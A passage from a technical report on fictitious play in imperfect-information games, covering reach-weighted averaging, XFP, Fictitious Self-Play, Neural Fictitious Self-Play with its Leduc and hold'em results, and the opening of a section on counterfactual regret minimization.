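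Fictitious play often runs into this problem because its best responses usually don't randomise, so they never reach many of the player's own information sets. In Kuhn poker, the best response to a player 2 who picks each action with equal probability always bets the Queen. It never reaches the decision that follows checking the Queen, but a complete strategy table has an entry there ("call"). Separate averaging gives this entry the same weight as one from a strategy that does check the Queen.

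### Kuhn's theorem and the weighted average

The remedy is to weight each past strategy by its reach probability, which is the probability that the player's own choices under that strategy lead to the information set, ignoring chance and the opponent.

A mixed strategy is a random choice among complete plans, each of which fixes an action at every information set. A behavioural strategy randomises independently at each information set. Two strategies are realization-equivalent if they give every point in the game tree the same probability, whatever fixed strategies the other players use. By Kuhn's theorem, every mixed strategy in a game with perfect recall has a realization-equivalent behavioural strategy, and vice versa.

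For a given mixture, let $X(I)$ be the probability that the player's own choices lead to information set $I$, and $X(I,a)$ the probability that they lead there and continue with action $a$. At $I$, the behavioural strategy plays $a$ with probability $X(I,a)/X(I)$. If $X(I)=0$, it can play anything there. The probability that it plays a whole sequence of actions is the product of these ratios along the path. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the probability that the mixture gives the sequence. The opponent and chance contribute the same factor under the mixture and the behavioural strategy.

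The cancellation works because, under perfect recall, every history in an information set contains the same earlier choices by the player. Without perfect recall, the theorem fails. Suppose a player picks Left or Right twice but forgets the first pick before making the second. An equal mixture of "Left both times" and "Right both times" always produces matching picks. To reproduce it with independent probabilities $p$ and $q$ of picking Left, the player would need $pq=\tfrac12$ and $(1-p)(1-q)=\tfrac12$, which is impossible. The same difficulty arises in team games such as bridge, which *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats as games between two forgetful players. Partners who agree on a joint random plan beforehand can play strategies that partners randomising independently cannot, but computing an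 equilibrium in these joint strategies is NP-hard.

Applied to past strategies $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_T$ drawn with probabilities $w_1,\dots,w_T$, Kuhn's construction gives

$$\bar\sigma(a\mid I)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,x_k(I)\,\sigma_k(a\mid I)}{\sum_k w_k\,x_k(I)},$$

where $x_k(I)$ is the own reach probability of $\sigma_k$. The weight $w_kx_k(I)$, divided by the sum of the weights, is the probability that the player drew strategy $k$, given that play has reached $I$. In the example the weights are 0.45 and 0.05, which gives 0.9 for *a*.

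### Fictitious play on the tree

Kuhn's theorem gives one way to run fictitious play on a game tree, which is to list every complete plan, write the payoffs in a table, and play the table as a one-shot game. The table is too big for all but the smallest games. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions each, so there are 64 plans per player. In Leduc poker, each player has 468 information sets and so more than $10^{140}$ plans, although many of them differ only at information sets that the plans never reach.

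*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) avoids the table with extensive-form fictitious play (XFP), which stores one behavioural strategy per player, the average so far. Each iteration works backwards through the tree to find a best response to the opponent's average, then mixes that response into the player's own average.

The update is the weighted average with two terms. Let $\bar\sigma_t$ be the current average, $\beta_{t+1}$ the new best response and $\alpha_{t+1}$ the weight of the response in the mixture. Substituting these into the formula above and subtracting $\bar\sigma_t(I)$ gives the rule that Heinrich and colleagues state as their Theorem 7:

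$$\bar\sigma_{t+1}(I)=\bar\sigma_t(I)+\frac{\alpha_{t+1}\,x_{\beta_{t+1}}(I)}{(1-\alpha_{t+1})\,x_{\bar\sigma_t}(I)+\alpha_{t+1}\,x_{\beta_{t+1}}(I)}\,\bigl(\beta_{t+1}(I)-\bar\sigma_t(I)\bigr).$$

With the classic weight $\alpha_{t+1}=1/(t+1)$, the fraction becomes $x_\beta/(t\,x_{\bar\sigma}+x_\beta)$, so the step size varies across information sets. If a deterministic best response does not lead to $I$, the fraction is zero and the average there does not change, so the update can skip every part of the tree that the response's own choices rule out. If the response does lead to $I$, the step is larger when the average reaches $I$ less often. For example, after 99 iterations with an average strategy whose own choices lead to $I$ with probability 0.01, the step is $1/(0.99+1)$, or about one half, compared with 1/100 for a uniform step.

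Each XFP average is realization-equivalent to the average that fictitious play would produce in the normal-form table, so XFP also converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. An XFP iteration takes time proportional to the number of game states, whereas an iteration of fictitious play on the table would take exponential time.

XFP also inherits fictitious play's slow worst cases. Heinrich and colleagues noted that, if Karlin's conjecture held, XFP might match the $t^{-1/2}$ rate of regret minimization. Games later constructed by Wang and by Abernethy and colleagues rule this out in general, because any payoff table is also a small game tree in which player 2 moves without seeing player 1's choice. For Kuhn poker, where each player has 64 plans, Robinson's bound is only $t^{-1/126}$.

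Schulze (2023), in *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm*, found that rounding errors in the update build up until the action probabilities no longer sum to one. In some runs the computed exploitability came out negative, although true exploitability cannot be. Rescaling the probabilities after every iteration fixed the problem.

### Weighted against separate averaging in Leduc poker

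Hendon, Whitta-Jacobsen and Sloth had already studied fictitious play on game trees in *Fictitious play in extensive form games* (1996). They called the right definition "somewhat problematic" and considered two candidates. If either process starts with enough uncertainty and converges, it converges to a sequential equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which play is also optimal at information sets that the equilibrium never reaches. But Heinrich and colleagues point out that neither version is guaranteed to converge in games with hidden information.

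They tested one of Hendon and colleagues' two versions against XFP in Leduc poker. Both programs computed best responses that were optimal at every information set. The two programs differed only in the averaging. Hendon and colleagues' version took the step $1/(t+1)$ everywhere, while XFP used the reach-weighted step. Each method was run five times for 400,000 iterations, starting from a random strategy each time. The uniform step produced noisy exploitability curves, and every XFP run ended much closer to equilibrium.

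Separate averaging does badly in the Leduc experiment, but this doesn't show that it never converges. Schulze argues that it does converge in two-player zero-sum games. His algorithm takes the uniform step towards a "best decision" at each information set, the action that earns most if the player follows the current average afterwards. He extends the claim to steps towards full best responses, the process that did badly in Leduc. His argument treats a small change at every information set as a small step, in the space of complete plans, towards a mixture of strategies that each change one decision. This mixture differs from the average of past responses, so even if Schulze is right, the process isn't fictitious play in the original sense.

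I would not rely too heavily on Schulze's proof. Its last step uses an inequality from the analysis of ordinary fictitious play, where a player's best-response payoff depends only on the opponent's strategy. But the payoff from a best decision also depends on the player's own current strategy, and Schulze does not work through the extra terms.

His numerical evidence is more solid but narrower. On a simplified poker game with 100 hands, one bet and one raise, where each player acts at most twice, exploitability fell about as fast under his algorithm as under XFP and basic counterfactual regret minimization. His method also only needs to count how often each action was best, which avoids the rounding errors.

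### Which errors fictitious play tolerates

XFP visits every state of the game in every iteration. A program that learns from sampled games can't do this, so both its best responses and its averages are inexact. Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, worked out how much inexactness the convergence theorem can absorb. Their process is

$$\sigma_{t+1}\in(1-\alpha_{t+1})\,\sigma_t+\alpha_{t+1}\bigl(b_{\epsilon_t}(\sigma_t)+M_{t+1}\bigr),$$

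where $b_{\epsilon}(\sigma)$ is the set of responses that earn within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, and $M$ is an error in the update itself.

The responses may fall short of the best by any amount $\epsilon_t$ that goes to zero, however slowly. The step $\alpha_t$ can be any sequence that goes to zero while its sum grows without limit. A step of $1/\sqrt t$ qualifies and gives recent responses more weight than the classic $1/t$. Even $1/\log t$ qualifies, but in Leslie and Collins's plot of matching pennies with a step of this kind, the strategies still swing widely after 200 rounds, when the step is about 0.19.

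The condition on $M$ is that, over any stretch of iterations whose steps add up to no more than a fixed total, the sum of the errors, each multiplied by its step, shrinks to zero as the process goes on. Random errors that average to zero meet this condition if the step shrinks faster than $1/\log t$, because they cancel. The theorem doesn't cover an error that keeps pushing the average in one direction, since it doesn't cancel, or a best-response learner that stops improving at some fixed distance from the optimum.

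The proof compares the process with a continuous-time version in which each player's strategy moves steadily towards a best response. In that version, the summed exploitability falls at least as fast as $e^{-s}$ over time $s$. With steps of $1/t$, the first $t$ iterations cover about $\ln t$ units of this time, which gives continuous-time fictitious play its $1/t$ rate. Small errors only move the process from one continuous path to a nearby one, and all the paths lead to equilibrium. The theorem gives no rate for the discrete process.

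In *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2023), each player works out how the opponent would respond next, adds that response to the opponent's average, and plays a best response to the result. Because the added response has weight $1/(t+1)$, the player's choice is within order $1/t$ of a true best response, so Leslie and Collins's theorem applies. Cloud and colleagues also prove convergence separately by extending Robinson's induction. On 1,000 random 30×30 payoff tables, their method almost always beat ordinary fictitious play once each had computed about 130 best responses.

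### Learning the average by counting

The reach-weighted formula requires the player's own reach probability under every past strategy at every information set. Heinrich and colleagues show that a program can instead estimate the same average from sampled games.

Their Corollary 9 covers a player who draws one past strategy from the intended mixture before each game and plays it against a fixed opponent strategy that gives every action positive probability. The frequencies of the player's actions at each information set then define a strategy that is realization-equivalent to the mixture.

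The example of entering and staying out shows why. Suppose the player plays 1,000 games, half with each past strategy. Strategy 1 enters 450 times and plays *a*, and strategy 2 enters 50 times and plays *b*, so the frequency of *a* after entering is 450/500 = 0.9. A strategy that seldom reaches an information set leaves few records there, so counting the records already weights each strategy by how often it reaches the set. Now suppose that after the player enters, the opponent ends the game four times out of five before the player can choose *a* or *b*. The records fall to 90 and 10, but the frequency is still 0.9 because the opponent removes the same fraction of both groups.

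The opponent has to give every action some probability because an information set that the opponent's play never reaches leaves no records. Players who learn from real play have the same problem. *Fictitious Play in Extensive-Form Games of Imperfect Information* (Castiglione and Arslan, 2025) describes earlier work showing that players who see only the moves made can settle on an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium, because they never learn what the others would have done elsewhere. Castiglione and Arslan prove convergence for a process that counts observed moves, but only for certain games in which all players share the same payoff, which excludes poker.

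### When the opponent changes between samples

Sampling against a fixed opponent that plays at random wastes most of the games on situations that good players seldom reach. Heinrich and colleagues therefore sample against the opponent's current average strategy, which yields more records from situations likely to arise in play. But that average changes from one iteration to the next, so the cancellation no longer holds.

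In the example, suppose the opponent always lets the game continue while the player uses strategy 1, but has learned to end it four times out of five by the time the player uses strategy 2. The 1,000 games then leave 450 records of *a* and 10 of *b*. The frequency of *a* is 450/460, about 0.98, even though the player's strategies are the same as before.

Heinrich and colleagues expect this bias to fade because the opponent's average strategy changes less in each iteration, so neighbouring batches of games come from nearly the same opponent. They do not prove this, and small steps alone do not guarantee it, because they can add up to a large change over many iterations. At iteration 10,000, for example, half of the opponent's record dates from after iteration 5,000. The bias fades when the average strategy settles, because most of the records then come from opponents close to the final one.

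The sampled average is biased at information sets that the opponent's best responses never lead to. Only the opponent's initial random strategy reaches them, and its weight in the average after $k$ iterations is about $1/k$, so a response from iteration 10 leaves ten times as many records there as a response from iteration 100. After 10,000 iterations, the first 100 account for about half of the records. This bias persists, but it may do little harm, because if the distorted strategy there became profitable to exploit, the opponent's best responses would start going there and records would accumulate faster again.

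### Fictitious Self-Play

Heinrich and colleagues combined sampled averaging with a learned best response in an algorithm they call Fictitious Self-Play (FSP). It needs only a simulator that deals the cards and applies the rules, and neither player has to know the other's strategy. An iteration has three steps:

- The program plays a few games. In some, both players use a blend of their average strategy and latest best response. In others, one player uses the best response throughout against an opponent using the blend.
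- Each player improves its best response by reinforcement learning, which means learning from the payoffs in recorded games which actions earn most. While the opponent's strategy stays fixed, the player faces an ordinary single-player decision problem.
- Each player updates its average strategy from records of its own best-response play. For each recorded decision, the program adds the response's action probabilities to running totals for that information set, and the average strategy is the totals divided by their sum.

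Learning can start from the previous best response instead of from scratch. Suppose a response earns within $\epsilon$ of the best possible against the old average, and the new average gives weight $\alpha$ to the opponent's latest response. The shortfall is still at most $\epsilon$ on the old part and at most $R$, the full range of payoffs, on the new part, so the response is within $\epsilon+\alpha(R-\epsilon)$ of the best against the new average. In Leduc poker, where payoffs run from −13 to 13 chips, a weight of 1/1,000 adds at most 0.026 chips to the shortfall. Heinrich and colleagues took this as a sign that a fixed amount of learning per iteration might be enough, but they left open whether it can guarantee convergence.

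The reinforcement learner stored only 40,000 games per player, with new games replacing the oldest. Once the memory was full, each iteration replaced only a few games, so the opponent's latest best response would have had too small a share of the stored games. The program compensated by using the latest response more often in the new games. This correction is approximate. It was tuned on 6-card Leduc along with the other settings, and the same settings were then used everywhere.

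### Sampling against full traversal

Heinrich and colleagues ran XFP and FSP for 300 seconds each on several games and measured exploitability as the sum over both players. XFP clearly did better in 6-card Leduc, but it learned more slowly than FSP in a 60-card version. The computation in an XFP iteration grows with the square of the number of cards, because the program considers every pair of hands, whereas the number of information sets FSP handles grows only in proportion to the number of cards.

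The gap was wider in river poker, the last betting round of limit hold'em played as a separate game. This version had a starting pot of 6 and allowed at most one raise. The five public cards are known, so a player can hold any of 1,081 hands, and there are over a million possible pairs of hands. The game has about 10 million states but only around 4,000 information sets.

One version made every hand equally likely, and the other used an expert poker player's realistic beliefs about what each player would hold by that stage. Player 1, for instance, held a hand from the same 16% of hands 99% of the time. With the expert's beliefs, FSP reached an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. XFP did about equally well in both versions because it does the same amount of computation for every state, however unlikely. FSP's exploitability was more than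 40% lower with the expert's beliefs than with uniform ones because its sampled games concentrated on the likely hands.

These timings compare two particular programs, so the size of the gap depends partly on how well each was written. The Leduc results still fit the explanation from scaling, in which full traversal does better while the whole tree is quick to visit, and sampling becomes relatively better as the number of states outgrows the number of information sets. But FSP's running totals need a row for every information set, and data recorded for one hand doesn't inform the strategy for similar hands. Heinrich and Silver addressed this limitation in 2016 by replacing the totals with a neural network.

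## Neural Fictitious Self-Play (2016)

In Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), Heinrich and Silver replaced the running totals with one neural network and trained another to learn the best response. They also dropped the central program that had assigned each player a strategy for each game. Instead, each player chooses its own strategy by tossing a biased coin before the deal.

### One game, step by step

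Each player has two networks. The action-value network takes an information set and estimates each action's payoff if the player acts as well as possible afterwards. To play its best response, the player takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random action to keep trying alternatives. The average-policy network takes the same input and gives a probability for each action.

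Each player also has two memories, one for each network. A game of Leduc poker goes like this:

1. Before the deal, each player picks a strategy for the whole game. It picks its best response with probability η and its average-policy network with probability 1 − η. Heinrich and Silver call η the anticipatory parameter and set it to 0.1.
2. After each of its decisions, the player stores the information set, the action, the reward and its next information set in its reinforcement learning memory, whichever strategy it is using.
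3. If it is using its best response, it also stores the information set and the action in its supervised learning memory.
4. For every 128 steps of play, the player draws two random batches of 128 records from each memory and adjusts the matching network after each batch.

With η at 0.1, both players use their average strategies in 81% of games, one player uses its best response in 18%, and both do in 1%.

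The action-value network learns by deep Q-learning, a method known for learning Atari video games from the screen. For a stored step with reward $r$ that led from $s$ to $s'$, the player adjusts the network to reduce

$$\bigl(r+\max_{a'}Q'(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr)^2,$$

where $Q'$ is an older copy of the network that the player refreshes every 300 updates. In poker the reward is zero until the hand ends, so information about wins and losses works its way back one decision at a time. The method can learn from games in which the player was using its average strategy, because it estimates the value of each action and not of the strategy that happened to choose it.

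The reinforcement learning memory holds 200,000 steps, and new steps overwrite the oldest. The best response should target the opponent's current average strategy, which already reflects the opponent's history, so old games only show an outdated opponent. The supervised memory holds 2 million records and discards them differently, because it has to represent the player's whole history.

### Why the best response must play whole games

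If both players always used their average strategies, each could still learn a best response by Q-learning. But neither would play it, so there would be no best-response actions to count toward the average.

The best response's actions are recorded in the right proportions only if the best response has made all of the player's choices since the start of the game. Recording what it would have done wherever the average strategy goes repeats the mistake of averaging separately at each information set. In the earlier example, past strategies 1 and 2 enter with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the correct average plays *a* with probability 0.9 after entering. If the average strategy does the entering, both past strategies leave equally many records at the second decision, and the frequency of *a* is 0.5. Tossing the coin again at every decision hardly helps. If the average strategy enters half the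 time and η is 0.1, the player enters with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54 while the first strategy is its best response, and with probability 0.46 while the second is, so the frequency of *a* is 0.54.

Playing the best response in one game out of ten also changes what the opponent learns against. Write $\pi$ for a player's average strategy and $\beta$ for its best response. The opponent faces the mixture

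$$\sigma=(1-\eta)\,\pi+\eta\,\beta=\pi+\eta\,(\beta-\pi).$$

Fictitious play moves the average towards $\beta$, so $\sigma$ is a forecast of the future average. After $t$ iterations, $\eta=0.1$ gives the average after another $t/9$ iterations with the same response. Heinrich and Silver took the idea from Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan, who studied continuous-time fictitious play in which players respond to a short-term prediction of the opponent's average. They showed that these anticipatory dynamics can make play more stable near an equilibrium if $\eta$ suits the game.

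In NFSP the weight of the forecast stays at η, whereas in Cloud and colleagues' anticipatory fictitious play it shrinks to zero over time. Against $\pi$, a best response to $\sigma$ can earn up to $\eta R/(1-\eta)$ less than the best response to $\pi$, where $R$ is the range of payoffs. In Leduc this bound is 2.9 chips. The bound is very pessimistic, but it does not go to zero, so Leslie and Collins's theorem does not prove that NFSP converges, even with perfect networks. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the process converges to a Nash equilibrium if the action values converge to the optimal ones, but this does not account for the constant η.

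The supervised memory leaves out games in which the player used its average strategy, because those records would only copy the average-policy network's own output. If they were included, the average would still move towards the latest best response, but with a step of $\eta/t$ instead of $1/t$, so the weight of the random starting strategy would fall as $t^{-\eta}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, that weight would still be about a fifth after 10 million games, when it should be one ten-millionth. The network's errors would also be stored as if they were best-response actions.

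### What the cross-entropy loss learns

The player trains its average-policy network $\Pi$ to give a high probability to each stored action, by minimising the average of $-\log\Pi(a\mid s)$ over the supervised memory. This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard one for classification. To see where its minimum lies, let $n(s,a)$ be the number of records of action $a$ at information set $s$, $n(s)$ the number of records at $s$, $N$ the size of the memory, and $f(a\mid s)=n(s,a)/n(s)$ the frequency of the action. Grouping the records by information set gives

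$$L=\sum_s\frac{n(s)}{N}\Bigl[-\sum_a f(a\mid s)\log\Pi(a\mid s)\Bigr].$$

Suppose there are two actions and *a* makes up 90% of the records. If the network gives *a* probability $p$, the bracket is $-0.9\ln p-0.1\ln(1-p)$. Its derivative, $-0.9/p+0.1/(1-p)$, is zero at $p=0.9$. For any number of actions, the bracket splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a f\log\Pi=-\sum_a f\log f+\sum_a f\log\frac{f}{\Pi}.$$

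The network has no influence on the first part. The second is never negative. Because $\ln x\le x-1$,

$$\sum_a f\ln\frac{\Pi}{f}\le\sum_a(\Pi-f)\le 0,$$

where the sums run over the actions that occur in the records, and equality holds only when $\Pi=f$. The loss is therefore smallest when the network reproduces the past frequencies. Those frequencies are the average strategy because a best response that seldom leads to an information set leaves few records there.

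A network with fewer parameters than the game has information sets cannot match every frequency. Training minimizes the sum of its errors, each weighted by $n(s)/N$, so the network fits common information sets well and may fit rare ones badly.

### Reservoir sampling

A long run produces more best-response records than the player's memory can hold, and the player does not know the run's length in advance. Reservoir sampling, which Jeffrey Vitter analysed in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (1985), keeps a uniformly random sample of fixed size $K$ of the records seen so far. The first $K$ records fill the memory. When record number $n>K$ arrives, the player stores it with probability $K/n$, replacing a stored record chosen at random.

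After $n$ records, each of them is in the memory with probability $K/n$. This is certainly true at $n=K$. Suppose it holds after $n-1$ records. The new record enters with probability $K/n$ by the rule. An older record leaves only if the player accepts the new one and picks that particular entry to overwrite, which has probability $(K/n)(1/K)=1/n$. It is therefore still there with probability

$$\frac{K}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac{K}{n}.$$

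So an action from the first hour of training is as likely to be in the memory as one from the last hour, and the memory has the same expected action frequencies as the full record. Each new best response changes the average by a step of about $1/t$, as in ordinary fictitious play.

A sliding window, which keeps the latest $K$ records, averages only recent best responses, so its average may never converge. Suppose both players in matching pennies best-respond to the opponent's last 99 moves. In one self-sustaining pattern, each player repeats a choice for 100 rounds and then switches, with player 2 switching 50 rounds ahead of player 1. By the end of a run, the window contains only one choice, so its average swings from all Heads to all Tails and back. The summed exploitability of the two windowed averages stays just above 1 forever. A longer window slows this cycle but does not reduce the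 size of the swings.

### Leduc poker

Heinrich and Silver tuned the settings by hand for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, then kept them fixed and tried other network sizes. The input was 30 zeros and ones that encoded the cards and bets, without any features designed by poker experts. Larger networks did better, and exploitability fell to 0.06 chips. XFP typically needs about 1,000 sweeps of the whole tree to get that far. In *BluffJAX*, a software library of hidden-information games, Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) report an exploitability of 2.37 chips for a player who picks every action with equal probability. They use the halved measure. If Heinrich and Silver did too, NFSP's exploitability was about 2.5% of that player's.

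Heinrich and Silver then changed one component at a time. With a sliding window as the supervised memory, NFSP diverged. With η at 0.5, exploitability stopped falling early, and they suspected that a value this large violates the stability conditions in Shamma and Arslan's analysis. A third version learned, but noisily, using exponentially averaged reservoir sampling, in which the chance of accepting a new record never drops below a set minimum, so old records are gradually replaced.

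Later tuning supports the small value of η. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that η = 0.1 gave the lowest summed exploitability in Leduc, while η = 0.5 won the most chips from fixed opponents, whether random or trained by counterfactual regret minimization. Fixed opponents don't adapt, so there is no cycle to damp and frequent best-response play does no harm.

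### An average that nobody plays against

Heinrich and Silver also tested whether the players needed to use the average strategy during training. They set η to 1, so that both players always used their Q-learning strategies, and trained the average-policy network without letting it influence play. They tried twelve combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory type and kept the best. The latest strategy was highly exploitable, as expected of one that hardly randomises, and the average strategy did not approach an equilibrium either.

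A modified game of matching pennies shows how this can happen. Player 1 wins 3 points when both choose Heads, wins 1 when both choose Tails, and loses 1 otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose Heads one time in three. If each player simply responds to the opponent's last move, play cycles through the four combinations, and each player's average strategy is Heads half the time. Against those averages, player 1 could earn 1 point per round by always playing Heads, and player 2 could hold player 1 to 0 by always playing Tails. The summed exploitability stays at 1. A fictitious player would correct this, because the excess of Heads in the opponent's average would change its next best response.

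Regret methods also train without using the average strategy, but they converge because each player's regret is low. If the observing network was accurate, the Q-learners in Leduc must have had high regret, which averaging cannot correct.

The experiment does not show that the missing feedback caused the failure, though, because setting η to 1 changes both what each player responds to and which situations it sees. Heinrich and Silver point out that Q-learning from a large memory is, in principle, also a response to the opponent's history, and they attribute the failure to the data instead. Two nearly deterministic players produce similar games that cover few situations, whereas NFSP's players mostly use a slowly changing mixed strategy.

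### Constant steps and iterated best response

To study the averaging separately from the networks, Heinrich and Silver ran XFP on the full game tree with constant steps in place of $1/t$. Smaller steps started more slowly but ended closer to equilibrium. With each constant step, exploitability seemed to level off rather than diverge. In matching pennies, the calculation that gave $\sqrt{2/t}$ for ordinary fictitious play gives a plateau near $\sqrt\alpha$ for a constant step $\alpha$, or about 0.1 for a step of 1/100. A constant step makes the weights of past responses decay exponentially, so the result suggested that exponentially averaged reservoirs might be good enough in practice. The sliding window also forgets, but it gives each record full weight until it drops out.

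A step of 1 discards all past strategies, so each player responds only to the opponent's latest best response. This iterated best response converges in finite two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. The players' last decisions are optimal after one iteration, because nothing the opponent does later can affect them. The decisions just before them are optimal after the next iteration, and so on back to the start of the game. The argument fails with hidden information, because the value of calling a bet depends on which hands the opponent bets, which depends on how often the player calls. In the Leduc test, iterated best response did not converge. Heinrich and Silver suggest that Poker-CNN, a 2016 program that trained against a small set of its own past strategies, might have similar problems, because replacing members of a small set resembles taking a large step.

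### Limit hold'em

For limit hold'em, the networks had 288 inputs and four hidden layers of 512 or 1,024 units. The supervised memory held 30 million records and used the exponentially averaged reservoir with a minimum acceptance probability of 0.25. Once that minimum applies, a stored record remains in memory for an average of 120 million further records, so the network learned an average weighted toward recent play instead of a uniform one.

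NFSP played against the three best programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. During training, its average strategy reached about −50 milli-big-blinds per hand against one of them, SmooCT. A "greedy-average" version, which always takes the average-policy network's most probable action, reached about −20. Heinrich and Silver used this version for the final matches.

| Opponent | Result of the greedy-average strategy (mbb/h) |
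|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

NFSP lost all three matches, but Heinrich and Silver called its results competitive with superhuman programs because the better half of the 2014 entrants won up to 50 mbb/h from one another. The result was remarkable for a program that started from the rules and raw cards. However, the matches are weak evidence of how close NFSP came to equilibrium.

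Matches are an especially poor way to judge the greedy version, because it may not be an equilibrium even if the average strategy is one. If the same rule is applied to the Kuhn poker equilibrium from the start of this report, Player 2 stops bluffing with the Jack, which it did only one time in three, and both players stop calling with the Queen. A best-responding opponent then wins 1/6 of a chip per game, averaged over the two seats, but would win nothing against the original strategy. The greedy version probably did better against SmooCT because it removes the small probabilities of bad actions, such as folding a strong hand, and SmooCT did not find the weaknesses this created.

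### How the networks' errors return to training

Some of those bad actions come from exploration. The best response acts randomly with probability ε, and the player stores these random actions along with the greedy ones. In Leduc, ε started at 0.06 and fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. The average of such a sequence is about twice its latest value, so the share of random actions in a uniform reservoir is about twice the current ε and goes to zero slowly. The random actions matter most at information sets that the player can reach only by acting randomly.

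In large games, the memory also holds too few records to cover most information sets. In limit hold'em, it had room for only one record for every few hundred thousand information sets, even after equivalent hands were merged. Most situations that come up in play have no record of their own, so there is no frequency to match. The network's output there depends on which other situations it treats as similar. Changing opponents also introduce the same bias that distorts the counts in sampled fictitious play.

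An error in one player's average-policy network also affects the opponent's training. In nine games out of ten, the opponent's Q-learner trains against the network's output instead of the true average of past best responses. If the error changes the opponent's payoff by at most δ for any strategy the opponent might use, a perfect best response to the network can earn up to 2δ less against the true average than the best response to that average would. The opponent stores that response and fits its own average to it, and the first player then trains against the result. If the network's error in some situation persists, Leslie and Collins's theorem does not guarantee that play converges.

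In the only direct test, Heinrich and Silver added random noise to XFP's best-response computation. Exploitability kept falling at every noise level, though more noise gave worse results. The averaging remained exact, so the test does not show how a biased average would affect exploitability.

### Reimplementations and other learners

NFSP's Leduc result has held up, with some tuning of the hyperparameters. Walton and Lisy found that OpenSpiel's defaults were not the best. They used four layers of 128 units, searched over learning rates, exploration and the refresh interval, and closely matched a stronger baseline from another research group. Rudolph and colleagues rewrote OpenSpiel's version in another framework and checked it against the original on Leduc. On five larger games, they found that NFSP usually did worse than simpler policy-gradient methods.

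Several groups kept the average-policy network and changed the best-response learner. Zhang and colleagues argued that Q-learning from a memory works badly against opponents who keep changing, especially in long games. They replaced it with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game. Their supervised memory stores the search's probabilities for all actions instead of the single action taken, which removes some sampling noise without changing which policy minimizes the loss. In 4×4 Othello, their version approached equilibrium and NFSP did not. Othello has no hidden information, so this result is evidence against the Q-learner but little evidence about the averaging. Zhang and colleagues also ran many games in parallel with shared networks, which made training on poker faster and steadier.

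*Optimize Neural Fictitious Self-Play in Regret Minimization Thinking* (2021) adds regret minimization to NFSP and reports reaching the same exploitability in Leduc poker in much less time. Reddi and colleagues used PPO and PQN, two recent reinforcement learning methods suited to running many games in parallel. Both methods tended to oscillate in Kuhn and Leduc poker when trained alone in self-play. They reached lower exploitability as best-response learners inside NFSP, but were still well short of equilibrium in Leduc after 10 million samples. In two-player hold'em, these NFSP versions usually lost to ReBeL, a program that searches ahead during play, even though ReBeL had trained on half as many samples.

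### Robots and patrols

Researchers have since applied NFSP to radar jamming, network security and air combat. The choice of loss matters in applications with continuous actions, such as joint positions. *RoboStriker* (2026) trains simulated humanoid robots to box, with a reservoir of a million records per robot and η at 0.1. Its best response chooses a 32-number code that a separate network turns into movement. *RoboStriker* fits the average policy by squared error, which is smallest at the mean of the stored actions, and that mean can be an action the robot never took. If past best responses dodged left half the time and right half the time, the mean is to stand still, whereas cross-entropy on a list of actions would have kept both dodges.

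The published algorithm also leaves it unclear how often the robots use their best responses. An equation gives η as the weight of the average policy, while the pseudocode gives it to the best response, so η = 0.1 means 90% best-response play in the equation and 10% in the pseudocode. The pseudocode also chooses randomly between the two policies at every time step, which loses the reach weighting. The robots still won 68.5% of bouts against opponents trained without an average-policy network against randomly drawn past policies, and 76.2% against opponents trained only against the latest policy. These are good results, but head-to-head win rates don't measure exploitability.

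*DiffFP* (2025) addresses a related limitation in the best response. It uses diffusion models to run fictitious play in continuous control. These models can represent several quite different actions for the same situation, where a simpler policy would blend them.

Stable training can also make a policy look better than it is. *Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) studies a drone that guards targets on a grid and must return to base to recharge, while an attacker who cannot see its battery decides when to strike. When both sides learned by ordinary Q-learning, the share of attacks the drone stopped fell from 0.25 in the first half of training to 0.09 in the second. In a preliminary NFSP run with a battery of 20 units, the share stopped by the drone's average policy settled at about 0.87, though a second run was noisier. But a strong hand-written patrol with the same battery stopped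 only 0.25 of attacks by a worst-case attacker. The learned attacker was therefore probably weak, and the 0.87 may reflect that more than the quality of the defence. Mareddy had not yet measured exploitability, which would show how well the drone's policy holds up against a worst-case attacker.

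## Counterfactual regret minimization and the solution of limit hold'em

Unlike NFSP, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) needs the average strategy only at the end. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the method in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). CFR runs a separate regret matcher at each information set, with one running total for each action available there. Regret matching on the whole game tree would need a total for every complete plan, which is impractical even in Leduc poker.

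### Counterfactual value and local regret

A regret matcher needs a payoff for each action, but an action in the middle of a game tree has no payoff of its own. CFR uses the counterfactual value, which is what action $a$ at information set $I$ would contribute to player $i$'s expected payoff if the player had deliberately steered towards $I$, taken $a$, and followed the current strategy from then on:

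$$v_i^\sigma(I,a)=\sum_{z\in Z(I,a)}\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)\;\pi_i^\sigma(Ia\to z)\;u_i(z).$$

The sum runs over the finished games $z$ that pass through $I$ and continue with $a$, and $u_i(z)$ is the payoff. The factor $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)$ is the product of the probabilities of every chance and opponent move leading to $z$, and $\pi_i^\sigma(Ia\to z)$ is the product of the player's own probabilities after $a$. The value is called counterfactual because it treats the player's own choices before $I$ as certain.

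The value of the information set is the average over actions, $v_i^\sigma(I)=\sum_a\sigma(I,a)\,v_i^\sigma(I,a)$. In round $t$, the instantaneous regret of an action is how much better it would have done than that average, and the cumulative regret is the running total:

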